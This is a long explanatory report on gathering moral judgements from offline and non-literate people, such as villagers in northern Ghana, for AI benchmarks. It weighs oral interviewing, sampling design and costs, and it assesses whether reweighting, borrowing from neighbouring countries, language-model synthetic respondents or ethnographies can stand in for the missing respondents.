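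The interviewers should speak the local variety of Dagbani but come from other villages, because people may not want a neighbour to hear what they think of sharing food or beating a child. Since interviewers can influence answers, the team also assigns them to villages at random where it can.

The questions come from conversations about recent quarrels, such as who should have shared a harvest or who insulted an elder. Local researchers draft them in Dagbani, then ask a few dozen people to explain each one in their own words. The Indian project Samiksha shows why it helps to write questions in the local language from the start. *Building Benchmarks from the Ground Up* (Hamna, Bhat and colleagues, 2025) describes its pilot, in which 15 people wrote 810 health questions in Hindi, Kannada and Malayalam. They also adapted 260 English questions from chatbot logs into each language, but the researchers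 left these out of the evaluation. Many made little sense outside the original conversation, or mentioned medicines and government schemes that didn't carry over well.

In the pilot, an example about snakebite led people writing new questions to produce several about rat bites. The Ghanaian team should therefore collect people's own stories before showing them any examples.

Each person interviewed has to understand what she is agreeing to. Contributors to World Wide Dishes could read the consent form in their own languages but often couldn't understand it, so the organisers wrote a shorter one and explained terms such as "cookies". In the villages, an interviewer would explain the study aloud, ask the person to say what will happen to her answers, and record her yes or no. She should be able to accept the interview but refuse to have it recorded.

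All participants should get the same payment for their time, even if they skip questions, so that nobody has a reason to guess. World Wide Dishes did not pay its contributors, and some ambassadors were reluctant to ask friends and family to work for free. The Samiksha pilot paid the people who wrote and evaluated material, but not the five civil-society organisations that advised on it. A village association in Ghana might reasonably expect something for its time too. It can also help set a payment for participants that makes up for lost work without pressuring poor people to agree.

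After analysing the answers, the team returns to some of the villages with a spoken summary. If most people condemned a man for refusing food, the team can ask whether they were thinking of rudeness or of a religious duty. Villagers can correct the explanation, but the team shouldn't change the counts, because then the most confident speakers at a meeting could overrule people who answered in private. According to the Collective Intelligence Project's *The Road to the India AI Impact Summit*, the expanded version of Samiksha took a sample of people's evaluations back to civil-society groups and other experts. This can catch misunderstandings, but experts may not know what the people who answered had in mind.

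Finally, the researchers share the findings, including how closely the AI systems matched the villagers' answers, on local radio or in voice messages. The body that approved the study gets a full copy of the questions and results.

### Asking and answering aloud

In the simplest oral format, a Dagbani speaker records each question once, and the interviewer plays it from a phone, repeats it on request and records the spoken answer. Everyone hears the same words in the same tone. But one recording may sound foreign in a district with a different dialect, and a second recording adds a new voice that could affect the answers. Listeners also can't look back at earlier options, so the team should record the options in several orders.

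Rating scales are harder to convert. An interviewer can first ask whether an act was right, wrong or neither. If the answer is "wrong", she lays out five stones and asks the person to pick up more of them the worse the act was. The person practises on one act that nearly everyone condemns and another that people consider a small fault. People may understand the scale and still give answers that don't fit the expected pattern, as happened when researchers used drawings with the Tsimane. Researchers can compare the share of people who call an act wrong, but four stones out of five may not mean the same as 8 out of 10 on the World Values Survey's scale.

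Interviewers can also present a moral question as a story. The interviewer tells the story, asks the listener to retell it, and corrects any errors once before asking for a judgement. Researchers can measure how much a detail matters in these villages by varying it at random, such as whether a man took a bag by mistake or on purpose.

Changing a question's setting can change the stakes, which weakens comparisons with other countries. For example, the CultureLens question about criticising a colleague's flawed project plan might become one about a neighbour building a roof with weak beams. Someone who normally prefers indirect criticism might speak bluntly here, because the roof could fall on the neighbour's children.

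Open answers let people give reasons that the researchers didn't expect. Two Dagbani speakers listen to each recording separately and sort it into categories, such as "he broke a promise" or "he shamed his family". The usual measure of how well they agree is:

kappa = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) ÷ (1 − agreement expected by chance)

If two speakers choose the same category 80% of the time and chance would produce 50%, kappa is 0.6. A third speaker can settle their disagreements, but the published data should keep the original choices. Categories that suit northern Ghana may not suit Peru. Researchers can therefore compare countries only on shared categories, which may leave out the most distinctive reasons.

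Perfect agreement between workers is an unrealistic target. In *PARIKSHA*, Watts, Gumma and colleagues (2024) had Indian workers choose the better of two AI responses or call a tie. Their agreement averaged a kappa of 0.54 overall and 0.50 on questions about local culture. The disagreement probably came from both carelessness and real differences of opinion, and kappa alone can't show how much came from each.

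### Hearing an answer and reading it

An oral study may produce different preferences from a written one, even if the wording stays the same. In *Same Words, Different Judgments*, Broukhim, Weibel and Jolly (2026) used 100 pairs of AI responses from PRISM. One group of Americans read the responses, and another heard a computer voice speak them. About nine people rated each response in each format. The two groups' average ratings favoured the same response in only 53 of the 100 pairs, little better than chance.

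That figure probably overstates the importance of the format. Two groups of nine readers would also disagree about some pairs, especially when the responses were almost equally good, and agreement rose when the researchers counted only pairs with a clearer winner. Still, in a separate test, hearing the responses changed preferences more for some prompts than for others, and this variation was unlikely to be chance. Readers also favoured longer responses more strongly than listeners did. Since all the participants were online Americans, nobody knows whether the effect would be larger or smaller among people who never read.

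Researchers can measure part of the problem by giving some online participants the oral version. Suppose 70% of internet users approve of an act in writing, 62% approve when an interviewer asks them, and 45% of offline villagers approve when an interviewer asks them. If the format affects online and offline people equally, it accounts for 8 points of the original 25-point gap, leaving 17. Many offline people can read, so researchers could test that assumption by randomly giving some of them a paper form, but they can't test it among people who can't read.

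Listening also takes longer than reading. In the American study, participants took an average of 136 seconds per comparison when listening and 79 seconds when reading. At the listening pace, 20 comparisons would take about 45 minutes, not counting any repetition or explanation.

### More villages or more interviews?

People in the same village often think alike, so interviewing twenty neighbours provides less information than interviewing twenty people from different places. Survey researchers measure this with the *intra-village correlation*, which is 0 if neighbours are no more alike than strangers and 1 if everyone in a village gives the same answer. The *design effect* is the number by which they must divide the sample to allow for it:

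design effect = 1 + (people per village − 1) × intra-village correlation

With 12 villages, 20 people in each and a correlation of 0.1, the design effect is 1 + 19 × 0.1 = 2.9. The 240 interviews are then worth about 83 from a simple random sample. An effective sample of 200 would take 580 interviews at 20 per village, but far fewer if the team spread them more widely:

| Villages | People in each | Interviews | Design effect | Effective sample | Margin of error (points) |
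|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 20 | 240 | 2.9 | 83 | 11 |
| 12 | 100 | 1,200 | 10.9 | 110 | 9 |
| 29 | 20 | 580 | 2.9 | 200 | 7 |
| 38 | 10 | 380 | 1.9 | 200 | 7 |
| 58 | 5 | 290 | 1.4 | 207 | 7 |

More interviews in the same 12 villages would never be enough, because the effective sample couldn't exceed 12 ÷ 0.1 = 120 however many people the team interviewed.

The correlation between neighbours' answers also varies by question. Neighbours might disagree about divorce as much as strangers do, but nearly all follow the same rule about sharing meat. At a correlation of 0.02, the original 240 interviews provide as much information as about 174 independent ones, but at 0.3 they provide only as much as 36. A small pilot can roughly estimate the correlation before the team decides how many villages to visit.

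An effective sample of 200 is still modest. If researchers compared one such sample of Dagbani speakers with another of a neighbouring people, the margin of error on the difference would be about 10 points. They could detect a large disagreement about whether a man may refuse to help his brother, but could easily miss a small one.

A related problem is that each AI response needs several raters. Broukhim and colleagues found that a single person's rating was unreliable and that a fairly dependable average required about nine raters. If all nine came from the same village, the average would mostly describe that village, so it would be better to recruit them from nine villages.

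### The price of reaching people

The best number of interviews per village depends on what it costs to get there. Suppose each village costs $400 in transport, meetings and household lists, and each interview costs another $20. These prices are hypothetical, but the formula is standard:

best number per village = √[(village cost ÷ interview cost) × (1 − correlation) ÷ correlation]

If answers within a village have a correlation of 0.1, it is cheapest to interview about 13 people per village. Interviewing 13 people in each of 34 villages would cost about $22,400 and give an effective sample of 200. Interviewing five people in each of 58 villages would cost $29,000, even though it needs only 290 interviews instead of 442. Where villages are a day's drive apart, it would make sense to interview more people in each one.

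The Indian projects show that people's pay can be a small part of a project's cost. Watts and colleagues report that their study, Pariksha, paid 10 rupees (about 12 US cents) for each judgement, which took around five minutes. At that rate, its roughly 91,000 human judgements cost about $11,000 in pay. Broukhim and colleagues paid their American participants $12 an hour, more than eight times what the Indian workers could earn.

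Hamna and colleagues also paid 10 rupees per question, so all 810 questions in the Samiksha pilot cost less than $100 in pay. That price excludes the work of coordinators, who had to train the question writers, tutor some individually and send questions back for revision, as the writers found the open-ended task hard at first.

In the Ghanaian example, paying 442 villagers $5 each would cost $2,210, while reaching their 34 villages would cost $13,600. Underpaying participants would therefore save little. Training, travel and listing households cost much more, and they are hard to fund without an organisation that already does this work.

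The United States used to pay for much of this work through the Demographic and Health Surveys, which sent interviewers to homes in dozens of poorer countries. The US government ended its support in early 2025 when it cut foreign aid, and money from the Gates Foundation has since kept some of the surveys going. The surveys mainly covered health, but they also asked whether a husband is justified in beating his wife for reasons such as burning the food. Those answers are reference judgements, many of them from people who can't read. If the surveys stop, AI researchers will lose a source of new answers, as well as interviewers and household lists that another study could have used.

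Funders are still paying for work on African languages. One programme funds projects in health, farming and justice (Whitehead, 2026, *LINGUA Africa Funds 26 Projects Covering 50+ African Languages*). A recording team that already visits a village could ask people a few questions about right and wrong at little extra cost, if the community agreed. But the answers would come from people who volunteered for the recording project, so researchers would still need a random sample to say how common each view was.

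### Whom the working projects reached

Such a partnership could build on, for example, WAXAL, a collection of African speech funded by Google. It had more than 11,000 hours in 21 languages at its launch in February 2026, according to TechCabal's *How Google wants to teach AI Africa's 2,000 languages*, and *WAXAL* (Diack, Nelson and colleagues, 2026) now reports over 14,100 hours in 27 languages. African universities and other partners led the collection and own the data.

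For most of the recordings, participants described pictures aloud, so they didn't need to read or write. The project recorded their age group, gender and language, but its list of collected details doesn't include literacy, schooling or internet use. Non-literate people may well be among the 5,021 speakers in the transcribed part, but nobody can identify them. Describing a picture of a market also doesn't reveal whether the speaker thinks the trader's prices are fair. The same team could have collected judgments by showing participants a picture of a quarrel and asking who was in the wrong.

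In the Democratic Republic of the Congo, where network restrictions kept some contributors to World Wide Dishes offline, an ambassador filled in the web form for them. Hall and colleagues don't say how many people this helped or whether they could read. The method could work for moral questions too, but people might answer an ambassador they know differently than they would a stranger, and the ambassador might tidy up their answers.

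Pariksha was a much larger evaluation, covering 30 models in 10 Indian languages. Watts and colleagues say that Karya, the company that supplied the workers, focuses on rural and marginalised communities. *PARIKSHA*, another account of the project, says the workers "represent the average Indian". The study can't support that claim because it collected no demographic information beyond native language. Workers used smartphones and could explain their choices aloud instead of typing. But they had to read the responses, and sometimes searched the internet to check facts, so the study almost certainly excluded non-literate people.

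Its workers also had no say in what counted as harmful. They rated grammar, quality and accuracy, but for ethical reasons the researchers had GPT-4 judge the responses in the harmful-content test, which spared the workers from reading abusive text.

Everyone who wrote questions for the Samiksha pilot already used chatbots regularly, and 14 of the 15 had a university education. Their questions about elders' advice and family pressure contain local knowledge that a translated test would miss, but we can learn little from them about people who have never used a chatbot. The expanded project covers 11 languages and over 100,000 human evaluations. The Collective Intelligence Project reports more than 25,000 questions in six subject areas, Karya's *End of The Year 2025* (2025) reports over 20,000 in four, and Microsoft also reports over 20,000. None of them gives the number of participants who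 were offline or non-literate.

Another Karya project, Sanmati, may come closer to collecting reference judgements from people online panels miss. It worked with 20,000 low-income women in eight Indian states to identify gender bias in six languages. Karya describes the women as evaluators as well as workers, but doesn't report how many could read or had their own phones.

| Project | Participants | Offline people | Non-literate people |
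|---|---|---|---|
| WAXAL | 5,021 speakers in the transcribed part | Possible, but not recorded | Possible, but not recorded |
| World Wide Dishes | More than 170 contributors and ambassadors | Some, through an ambassador | Not reported |
| Pariksha | Native speakers of 10 Indian languages | Unlikely | Almost certainly none |
| Samiksha pilot | 15 question writers | None | None |
| Sanmati | 20,000 low-income women | Not reported | Not reported |

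Telephone surveys let researchers reach villagers without traveling to them. A person can call and ask the questions, or a computer can play them and have people press 1 for "right" and 2 for "wrong". Voice messages give people more time to think but usually require a smartphone and data. Automated calls miss people without phones, and they can't detect whether someone is confused or whether her husband is listening.

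An AI interviewer might solve some of these problems by understanding spoken answers and asking follow-up questions. But speech recognition isn't yet good enough in most of the missing languages. Diack and colleagues trained three models on WAXAL's recordings and counted the words they got wrong, left out or added. The best model averaged about 42 errors per 100 words, and made about 76 in Ikposo, a language of Togo and Ghana. In Malagasy, one model made about 23 errors per 100 words and another made about 106 because it kept repeating itself. In one Akan recording, a model turned women who were standing into women at a shop counter. A similar mistake in a moral story could turn "he took it by accident" into "he took it".

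These were fairly small models, and larger ones may do better. TechCabal also describes a maternal health chatbot in Ghanaian languages that developers built using more than 5,000 hours of local speech, so voice systems may already be useful for narrower subjects. For moral questions, a computer could play recorded questions and save the answers for two local speakers to interpret. If 442 people each spoke for 15 minutes, the two interpreters would need about 221 hours in total for each to hear every answer once.

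## Can existing data or AI models stand in for the missing people?

Visiting dozens of villages and listening to hundreds of hours of recordings is slow and expensive, so researchers have looked for ways to estimate people's answers without asking them. They can reweight the answers they already have, use answers from similar countries, have a language model answer in people's place, or search old ethnographies. Each method assumes that the missing people resemble someone else in a particular way, and researchers can rarely check this for the people they most want to know about.

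### Reweighting the people who answered

In *post-stratification*, researchers divide a sample into groups, calculate each group's average answer, and combine the averages according to each group's share of the population. Suppose half of a country's adults finished secondary school, but 90% of an online sample did. If 70% of the respondents who finished and 40% of the others approve of some act, the raw approval rate is 67%. Weighting each group by one half lowers it to 55%.

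Bethlehem's condition for weighting implies that the weighted estimate will still be wrong if participants differ from others in the same group. Suppose 80% of the adults who didn't finish school are offline, and only 20% of those approve. The true rate in the group is then 24%, not 40%. Even if the sample is right about everyone else, the national rate is 47%, so weighting has removed only 12 points of a 20-point error.

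Researchers who want to adjust for age, gender, schooling and region all at once soon have groups with hardly anyone in them. *Multilevel regression and post-stratification* deals with this by predicting each group's answer from its characteristics and mixing the prediction with the group's own average:

group estimate = w × own average + (1 − w) × predicted average

The weight w is n ÷ (n + k), where n is the number of respondents in the group and k is larger when similar groups tend to answer alike. If k is 12 and four rural women over 60 have answered, w is 0.25. If none of the four approves and the model predicts 40%, the estimate is 30%. If none have answered, w is zero and the estimate is the predicted 40%. The method can produce a figure for older rural women without hearing from any of them, but it can't make up for a sample with no offline people.

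Laajaj and colleagues found that personality questions worked better online than in door-to-door interviews, and adjusting for schooling did not help explain the difference. The Global Study of Everyday Norms had a more encouraging result. It surveyed over 25,000 people in 90 societies, and on average 70% of each society's participants were students. Eriksson, Vartanova and Strimling (2026) report in *Large language models underestimate and partly misrepresent cultural variation in everyday norms* that the study's national averages on three questions about values still correlated at 0.73 to 0.85 with those from representative surveys.

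Unrepresentative samples can therefore rank countries fairly well. But if students everywhere were 20 points more permissive than other people, the correlation could be perfect while every national figure was wrong. Eriksson and colleagues also found that the students' averages almost exactly matched those of the full sample, but this is weak evidence about non-students because students made up most of that sample.

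### Borrowing from similar countries

In 2020, Michael Muthukrishna and colleagues published a measure of *cultural distance*, which they adapted from one that geneticists use to compare populations. It is the share of the variation in people's answers that lies between two countries and not within them. For one yes-or-no question, with both countries counting equally:

distance = variance between the countries ÷ total variance

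If 70% of people approve in one country and 30% in the other, the variance between the countries is 0.2² = 0.04 and the total variance is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, so the distance is 0.04 / 0.25 = 0.16. Even with a 40-point gap, 84% of the variation is between people in the same country. Muthukrishna and colleagues combined many World Values Survey questions this way.

A researcher could estimate a missing country's answers from those of countries that answer similarly, assuming that countries with similar answers to some questions have similar answers to others. But she can't measure that similarity without some answers from the missing country's people. The World Values Survey has not reached Chad, so she would have to choose comparison countries on other grounds, such as a shared border. Chad borders two countries in the survey's seventh wave, Libya and Nigeria. If 20% of Libyans and 60% of Nigerians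 approved of some act, her estimate for Chad could be anything from 20% to 60%, depending on how much weight she gave each country.

Where Afrobarometer has interviewed people, a researcher could use its questions about government to measure how similar countries are. She would then have to assume that countries with similar views on military rule also have similar views on topics such as divorce. She can test this by setting aside Kenya's answers, predicting them and comparing the predictions with the real answers. But if surveys in Chad's neighbours also missed nomadic herders, the estimate for Chad will leave them out too.

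### Asking a model to answer

A *synthetic respondent* is a language model that a researcher prompts or trains to answer as a member of some population. Early results looked promising. Lisa Argyle and colleagues gave GPT-3 the backgrounds of real participants in an American election study, and the correlations between its answers and theirs were 0.90 to 0.94, according to *When Can You Trust Your Synthetic Users?* (2026). But American politics is close to the easiest possible test, because so much is written about it online.

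*Which Humans?* (Atari, Xue and colleagues, 2023) compared models' responses to psychological tests with those of people around the world, and found that the models most resembled people in Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic societies. The resemblance weakened as cultural distance from these societies increased, with a correlation of −0.70. This finding concerns models' default answers, so a model that normally answers like an American might still predict Malians' answers accurately when a prompt asks for them.

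Eriksson and colleagues asked GPT-5, GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro to estimate how appropriate people in each of the 90 societies would find 150 scenarios, such as flirting or arguing in a particular setting. Within a society, the models ranked the scenarios well, with estimates that had average correlations of 0.83 to 0.87 with people's ratings. But for a single scenario compared across societies, the correlations averaged only 0.23 to 0.33, and the models' estimates varied less than half as much as people's ratings did. So a model may be good at predicting that Kenyans mind shouting more than talking, but poor at predicting whether they mind shouting more than Koreans do.

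For all four models, the correlation within societies was lowest in the 16 African societies, at 0.76 to 0.79, compared with 0.86 to 0.91 in the West. Errors were also larger in less developed societies. Most of this pattern disappeared once the researchers allowed for how unusual each society's ratings were and how much they varied between scenarios, so a shortage of text may not be the main cause.

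Prompting in the local language helped a little, but none of the four models recovered the differences between Algerian and Saudi participants' ratings, whether prompted in English or Arabic. Participants in both countries had answered the same Arabic questionnaire.

Results also depend on the subject, so a good result on one subject is weak evidence about another. *SocioBench* (2025) compared seven models on sociological survey questions. All seven scored lower for Africa than for Asia on religion, but six scored slightly higher for Africa on citizenship.

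### Training a model on survey answers

Models do better when researchers train them for the task. Cao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Specializing Large Language Models to Simulate Survey Response Distributions for Global Populations*, trained seven open models on World Values Survey answers from 46 countries to match the probability of each option to the share of people who chose it. They held out all eight African countries in the survey's seventh wave and a second group of 11 countries with medium-sized economies, which included Peru, Thailand and two of the African countries, Nigeria and Morocco. Kazakhstan, Kyrgyzstan and Tajikistan were in the training data, so the study doesn't test how well the method would work for a Central Asian country with no survey data.

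The table gives results for Llama 3 8B Instruct, which did best on familiar questions in the African countries. A score of 1 means the predicted distribution of answers is identical to the real one. As a check, Cao and colleagues also put a randomly chosen wrong country in each prompt.

| Countries and questions | Before training | Trained, wrong country named | Trained, right country named |
|---|---|---|---|
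| African, familiar questions | 0.650 | 0.826 | 0.881 |
| African, new questions | 0.589 | 0.751 | 0.783 |
| Second held-out group, familiar questions | 0.657 | 0.833 | 0.890 |
| Second held-out group, new questions | 0.584 | 0.764 | 0.784 |
| Training countries, new questions | 0.585 | 0.756 | 0.777 |

Training clearly helped, but on familiar questions in Africa, about three-quarters of the improvement remained when the prompt named the wrong country. The model had learned much more about how people everywhere tend to answer those questions than about how Kenyans or Tunisians differ from other people. It also did worse on new questions about countries it had trained on than on familiar questions about African countries it hadn't.

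More importantly for moral evaluation, none of these tests included the survey's 35 questions on religion and ethics. Cao and colleagues used those questions only to check the models during development, and only for the training countries. The African scores therefore cover subjects such as trust, corruption and politics, but not whether divorce or bribery is justifiable. The models' earlier training data may also have included published results from the African countries, since the survey's data were already public.

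It is hard to say how much better the trained models are than simply borrowing answers from other countries. On familiar questions in Africa, Cao and colleagues scored 0.518 by copying the answers from the training country and question whose wording was most similar, and 0.509 by averaging all the training countries. Those scores are suspiciously low, because an average of 46 countries ought to do about as well as a trained model given the wrong country, which scored 0.826. An estimate from well-chosen neighbours might do much better than either method.

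*Distribution Shift Alignment Helps LLMs Simulate Survey Response Distributions* (2025) reports that a newer training method is more accurate on unseen countries. It also reports that the method's estimates were closer to a group's real answers than the training data were for 97% of the demographic groups it examined in the World Values Survey. If that holds up, the method could help with groups that have few survey respondents.

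Results from Europe suggest that AI models improve only slightly on simpler methods, even where data are plentiful. *Using AI to Simulate the Behaviour of European Populations* (2026) tested a trained model on 278 new questions. Its average total variation distance from groups' real answers was 0.045, compared with 0.051 for an ordinary statistical model using demographics and 0.056 for giving every group the national figure. The trained model therefore reduced the error by about one percentage point compared with the national figure, but Chad may have no national figure to start from.

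### Personas built from real respondents

Most synthetic respondents are described by country, age and level of schooling, but people who share all three can have very different values. In *Improving Cross-Cultural Survey Simulation with Calibrated Value Personas*, Abels, Fernandez Domingos and colleagues (2026) described people by their values instead. They wrote short descriptions of real World Values Survey respondents, based on their answers to the ten items behind the Inglehart–Welzel map. A model then answered other survey questions in the role of each person, and the researchers averaged the results.

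The personas reduced errors for most combinations of model and country, and helped most in countries such as Ghana that are scarce in training data. The models' answers were still less varied than people's. The usual remedy is to flatten the probabilities, but this also pulls the average towards the middle of the scale. Abels and colleagues corrected for this with the formula:

new probability ∝ p^(1/T) × exp(β × r)

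Here p is the model's original probability for an option and r is the option's position on the scale. A larger T spreads the answers out, and the researchers choose β to keep the average the same.

This approach requires real answers from the country it simulates. Building Ghanaian personas required interviews with Ghanaians, and the researchers chose T by comparing the model's answers with people's answers to other questions. The study therefore doesn't show that personas can replace interviews in a country nobody has surveyed. It may show how to get more from a few interviews, because most of the improvement came from the first few personas. Those interviews would still have to include offline people for the results to represent them.

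### Ethnographies

The Human Relations Area Files, a non-profit archive at Yale University, holds ethnographies of several hundred societies. Its staff index each paragraph by subject, so researchers can quickly find passages about topics such as sharing food or punishing theft. Curry and colleagues used the archive for their study of cooperation in 60 societies. The archive covers many oral-tradition communities that have never appeared in a survey, and readers may understand a rule far better from the account of an ethnographer who lived in a village for a year than from a rating between 1 and 10.

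But an ethnography rarely contains individual answers, so a researcher can't tell how many people share a view or whether women agree with men. Many of the texts are also decades old, and the grandchildren of herders they describe may now live in a city. Most authors were outsiders, including anthropologists, missionaries and colonial officials, and few communities had a say in what was written about them.

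Using an ethnography as a reference judgement assumes that its author understood the community's rule, that most people accepted it, and that they still do. Asking people from that community today would test these assumptions directly. Without that test, ethnographies are better for finding topics and possible answers for a new questionnaire than for marking a model's answers right or wrong.

### Who checks the substitute?

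Researchers can measure a substitute's error only where they have real answers, and those places may be easier to predict. *Can AI "digital twins" replace human respondents?*, by Morris, Leff and Enns, found that accuracy varied by question even within the United States. Their simulated Americans came within 2.1 points of a real poll on approval of Donald Trump, a question pollsters ask constantly, but the error reached 12.8 points on newer or less prominent questions. Anyone who had tested the method only on presidential approval would have overestimated its accuracy on those other questions. The report comes from Verasight, which has an interest in the result because it sells surveys of real people.

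*Validating LLM-Generated Synthetic Survey Samples* (2026) argues that researchers must validate each method for each use. Validating one for offline Chadians would require answers from them. Researchers could run a partial test using household surveys that record internet use, by training a model on the online respondents and checking how well it predicts the offline respondents' answers. *Distribution Shift Alignment Helps LLMs Simulate Survey Response Distributions* describes a similar test, in which the method stayed accurate for demographic groups missing from its training data. That result is encouraging, but the data came from a European survey, so it doesn't show that a model trained on Chadian internet users could predict what offline herders think.

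The problem gets worse if developers use generated answers to grade other models. A model that shares the mistakes in those answers will score better than a more accurate one, as with answers from an online sample. Using another company's model as the judge may not help much, because the models in the study by Eriksson and colleagues tended to do well and badly on the same scenarios, with correlations between models of 0.70 to 0.77. Mihalcea, Ignat and colleagues (2025) argue in *Why AI Is WEIRD and Shouldn't Be This Way* that labels from models trained on a Western perspective carry existing biases into new training datasets.

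AI-generated preferences can also differ from real ones in ways that affect tests like PRISM, where people choose between AI responses. *Distorted Perspectives of LLM-Simulated Preferences* (Kuric, Demcak and Krajcovic, 2026) compared how language models and 2,073 people chose between designs. The models' most popular design matched the people's in 53% of the 78 tasks, or 65% with a newer model. The tasks concerned things like app layouts, not morality, but the models had detailed information about the participants and were shown the same images.

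### Is a rough estimate better than nothing?

Defenders of these methods reply that a tested estimate is better than none. Models already answer questions from people in countries without survey data, and leaving those people out of a benchmark in effect treats them as agreeing with everyone else. Naming the right country made Cao and colleagues' predictions for Africa more accurate. Eriksson and colleagues found that Claude Opus 4.6's estimates were closer to a society's average than 82% of that society's respondents' ratings were, though in the worst case the figure was 17%. The model would therefore usually give a better estimate of the average than one randomly chosen resident would.

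That is a good argument for using estimates to plan research. A developer could use them to decide where to send interviewers or to predict which questions are most likely to divide people. But one resident is a weak standard of comparison. Claude Opus 4.6 missed societies' average ratings by 0.68 points on a scale five points wide, the smallest error of the four models. If individual ratings have a standard deviation of 1.5 points, the average of three randomly chosen people would miss by about the same amount, and the average of ten by about 0.4.

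The argument is weaker when the estimate decides whether a model passes. Cao and colleagues warn against relying on simulated survey answers today, and Abels and colleagues say that synthetic answers shouldn't replace public consultation or inform high-stakes decisions. Instead of estimating a figure or leaving it out, researchers can publish the range within which it must lie. Even an accurate prediction of what a Chadian herder would say gives her no chance to object to the question. Pew Research Center expects that AI may come to imitate people's answers more closely, but says that the point of polling is to ask real people what they think.

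## Can coverage be judged without the missing people?

A researcher from outside a population can partly judge how well a dataset covers it. She can mostly work out who is missing, and she can put limits on how much they could change a result, though the limits may be wide. But coverage also depends on whether the test questions are about the right things, and she can't tell that without help from members of the population.

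A dataset can do well on one of these and badly on another. A survey might reach every kind of Malian but ask them only about taxes. The thirty Bengali speakers who worked on BengaliMoralBench could write good questions, but they were too few to show how Bengali speakers in general would answer them.

### Comparing a dataset with a census

To find out who is absent, researchers can compare the people in a dataset with a census. Yang, Dempsey and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring the Big Data Paradox for various estimands using vaccination data*, did this for a Covid-19 survey that about 25,000 Facebook users in India answered each week in 2021:

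| Share of adults | Facebook survey | After weighting | 2011 census |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women | 16% | 34% | 48% |
| No college education | 26% | 26% | 87% |
| Rural | 27% | 25% | 69% |

Without interviewing anyone outside the survey, the researchers could see that it had far too few women and rural people. They could also see that Facebook's weights adjusted for age and gender but not for schooling or location.

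Researchers can tell from recruitment records that a group is missing, even without a census. If people could enter a study only by typing English into a website, it almost certainly excluded people who can't read. But many datasets don't record whether participants can read or how often they go online. A census can also miss some of the same people, such as nomadic herders.

Counting questions by region can also make coverage look broader than it is. SimpleQA is a test of 4,326 short factual questions that OpenAI released in 2024. Zahra and colleagues found that 362 of them, or 8.4%, concern the Global South, a loose term for the poorer countries of Africa, Asia and Latin America. But 117 of those 362, or 2.70% of the whole test, ask when a particular Colombian municipality was founded. Without Colombia's 128 questions, the Global South's share falls to 5.41%.

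Zahra and colleagues trace the 117 questions to a single contributor. That is plausible but hard to confirm because, as *SimpleQA Verified* (2025) notes, OpenAI didn't release the contributors' identities. That paper, which introduces a cleaned-up version of the test, counts 119 such questions and suggests that badly designed incentives led people to write many similar ones.

SimpleQA tests facts, so the Colombian questions don't misrepresent anyone's values. But if one enthusiast in Ghana wrote 117 questions about funerals for a moral test, a count of questions would make Ghana look well covered. Developers should count people as well as questions, and report how many questions the busiest contributor wrote.

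### How far could the result move?

Manski (2026), in *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined*, recommends starting with no assumptions at all about missing answers. Take again the hypothetical country where 40% of adults are online and 70% of those approve of some act. Online people who approve make up 28% of all adults. If no offline adult approves, national approval is 28%, and if every offline adult approves, it is 28 + 60 = 88%. In general:

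covered share × covered approval ≤ true approval ≤ covered share × covered approval + uncovered share

The range is always as wide as the uncovered share, which is 60 points here. Interviewing more internet users would make the 70% figure more precise, but it wouldn't narrow the range.

Researchers can narrow it by assuming something about offline adults:

| Assumption about offline adults | National approval |
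|---|---|
| None | 28% to 88% |
| They approve no more often than online adults | 28% to 70% |
| Their approval is within 20 points of online adults' | 58% to 82% |
| They approve exactly as often as online adults | 70% |

The last two assumptions rule out this country's true figure, which is 46%. Manski calls this trade-off the "Law of Decreasing Credibility", meaning that stronger assumptions make a conclusion less credible. Yet researchers very often make the assumption in the last row, that missing answers resemble the ones they have.

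How useful such a range is depends on how many people are missing. If 10% of a country's adults are offline, the range is only 10 points wide. *Bounding MrP* (2026) also found narrow ranges when it applied Manski's approach to Swiss referendums and American opinion on same-sex marriage, although those studies were missing detailed census data rather than people's opinions. The usual objection, that the ranges are too wide to use, is fair for a country where 60% of adults are offline. The statistician William Cochran helped propose a similar approach in 1954, but Manski reports that Cochran later decided the possible errors were too large for it to be useful.

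Even a wide range can rule out some predictions. A model that predicts 20% approval is wrong whatever offline people think. Predictions of 70% and 46% are both within the range, so a benchmark with only online answers gives no good reason to rank either model above the other as a guide to the whole country. To rank them, researchers only need to know whether more than half of offline adults approve, which would put the 70% model closer to the truth, or fewer than half, which would put the 46% model closer.

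They could find out by interviewing a small sample of offline people. Suppose the sample is equivalent to 200 randomly chosen offline adults, after allowing for neighbours who think alike, and 30% approve. The margin of error on that 30% is about 6 points. Because offline adults are 60% of the country, this adds about 4 points of uncertainty in either direction to the national estimate of 28 + 0.6 × 30 = 46%. The range of possible national figures therefore shrinks from 60 points to about 8. Even a sample equivalent to 50 randomly chosen adults would shrink it to about 15.

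These figures depend on offline people agreeing to take part and understanding the question as online people do. If half of those selected refuse, researchers still have no answers for 30% of the country. Without any assumptions about how those people would answer, the range runs from 37% to 67%, before allowing for sampling error.

### Why more volunteers don't help

So far, the online answers have come from a random sample of internet users. Most AI studies use volunteers, who may differ from other internet users as well as from offline people. Meng (2018), in *Statistical Paradises and Paradoxes in Big Data (I)*, shows that the error in any sample's average is exactly:

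error = ρ × √[(1 − f) ÷ f] × σ

Here f is the share of the population that took part, σ is the standard deviation of everyone's answers, and ρ is the correlation between a person's answer and whether she took part. If people who approve are more likely to take part, ρ is positive and the survey overestimates approval. In a random sample, chance determines who takes part, so ρ is close to zero.

Suppose the hypothetical country has 10 million adults and a website collects answers from 100,000 of them. About 1.1% of the people who approve take part, compared with 0.9% of everyone else, so ρ is only 0.01. σ is about 0.5, and because f is 1%, the square root is about 10. The error is therefore 0.01 × 10 × 0.5 = 0.05, or 5 points. A random sample of about 100 people would typically be as accurate, yet the usual formula would give the website's estimate a margin of error of only 0.3 points.

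If the website becomes ten times as popular and people who approve remain about a fifth more likely to take part, it will have a million answers and the same 5-point error. The increase in f alone would have reduced the error, but ρ also rises to about 0.03, which cancels the gain. The apparent margin of error falls to 0.1 points, so the extra data makes a wrong estimate look more certain, which Meng calls the Big Data Paradox.

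A correlation this small is realistic. Meng estimated from a large American election survey that ρ was about −0.005 for supporting Donald Trump in 2016. With that correlation, answers from 2.3 million people would be about as accurate as a random sample of 400. *The Persistent Non-Response Bias in a Sample-Matched Poll* (2026) found that in a poll for the 2024 election, states with larger samples had larger errors in predicting Trump's share of the vote.

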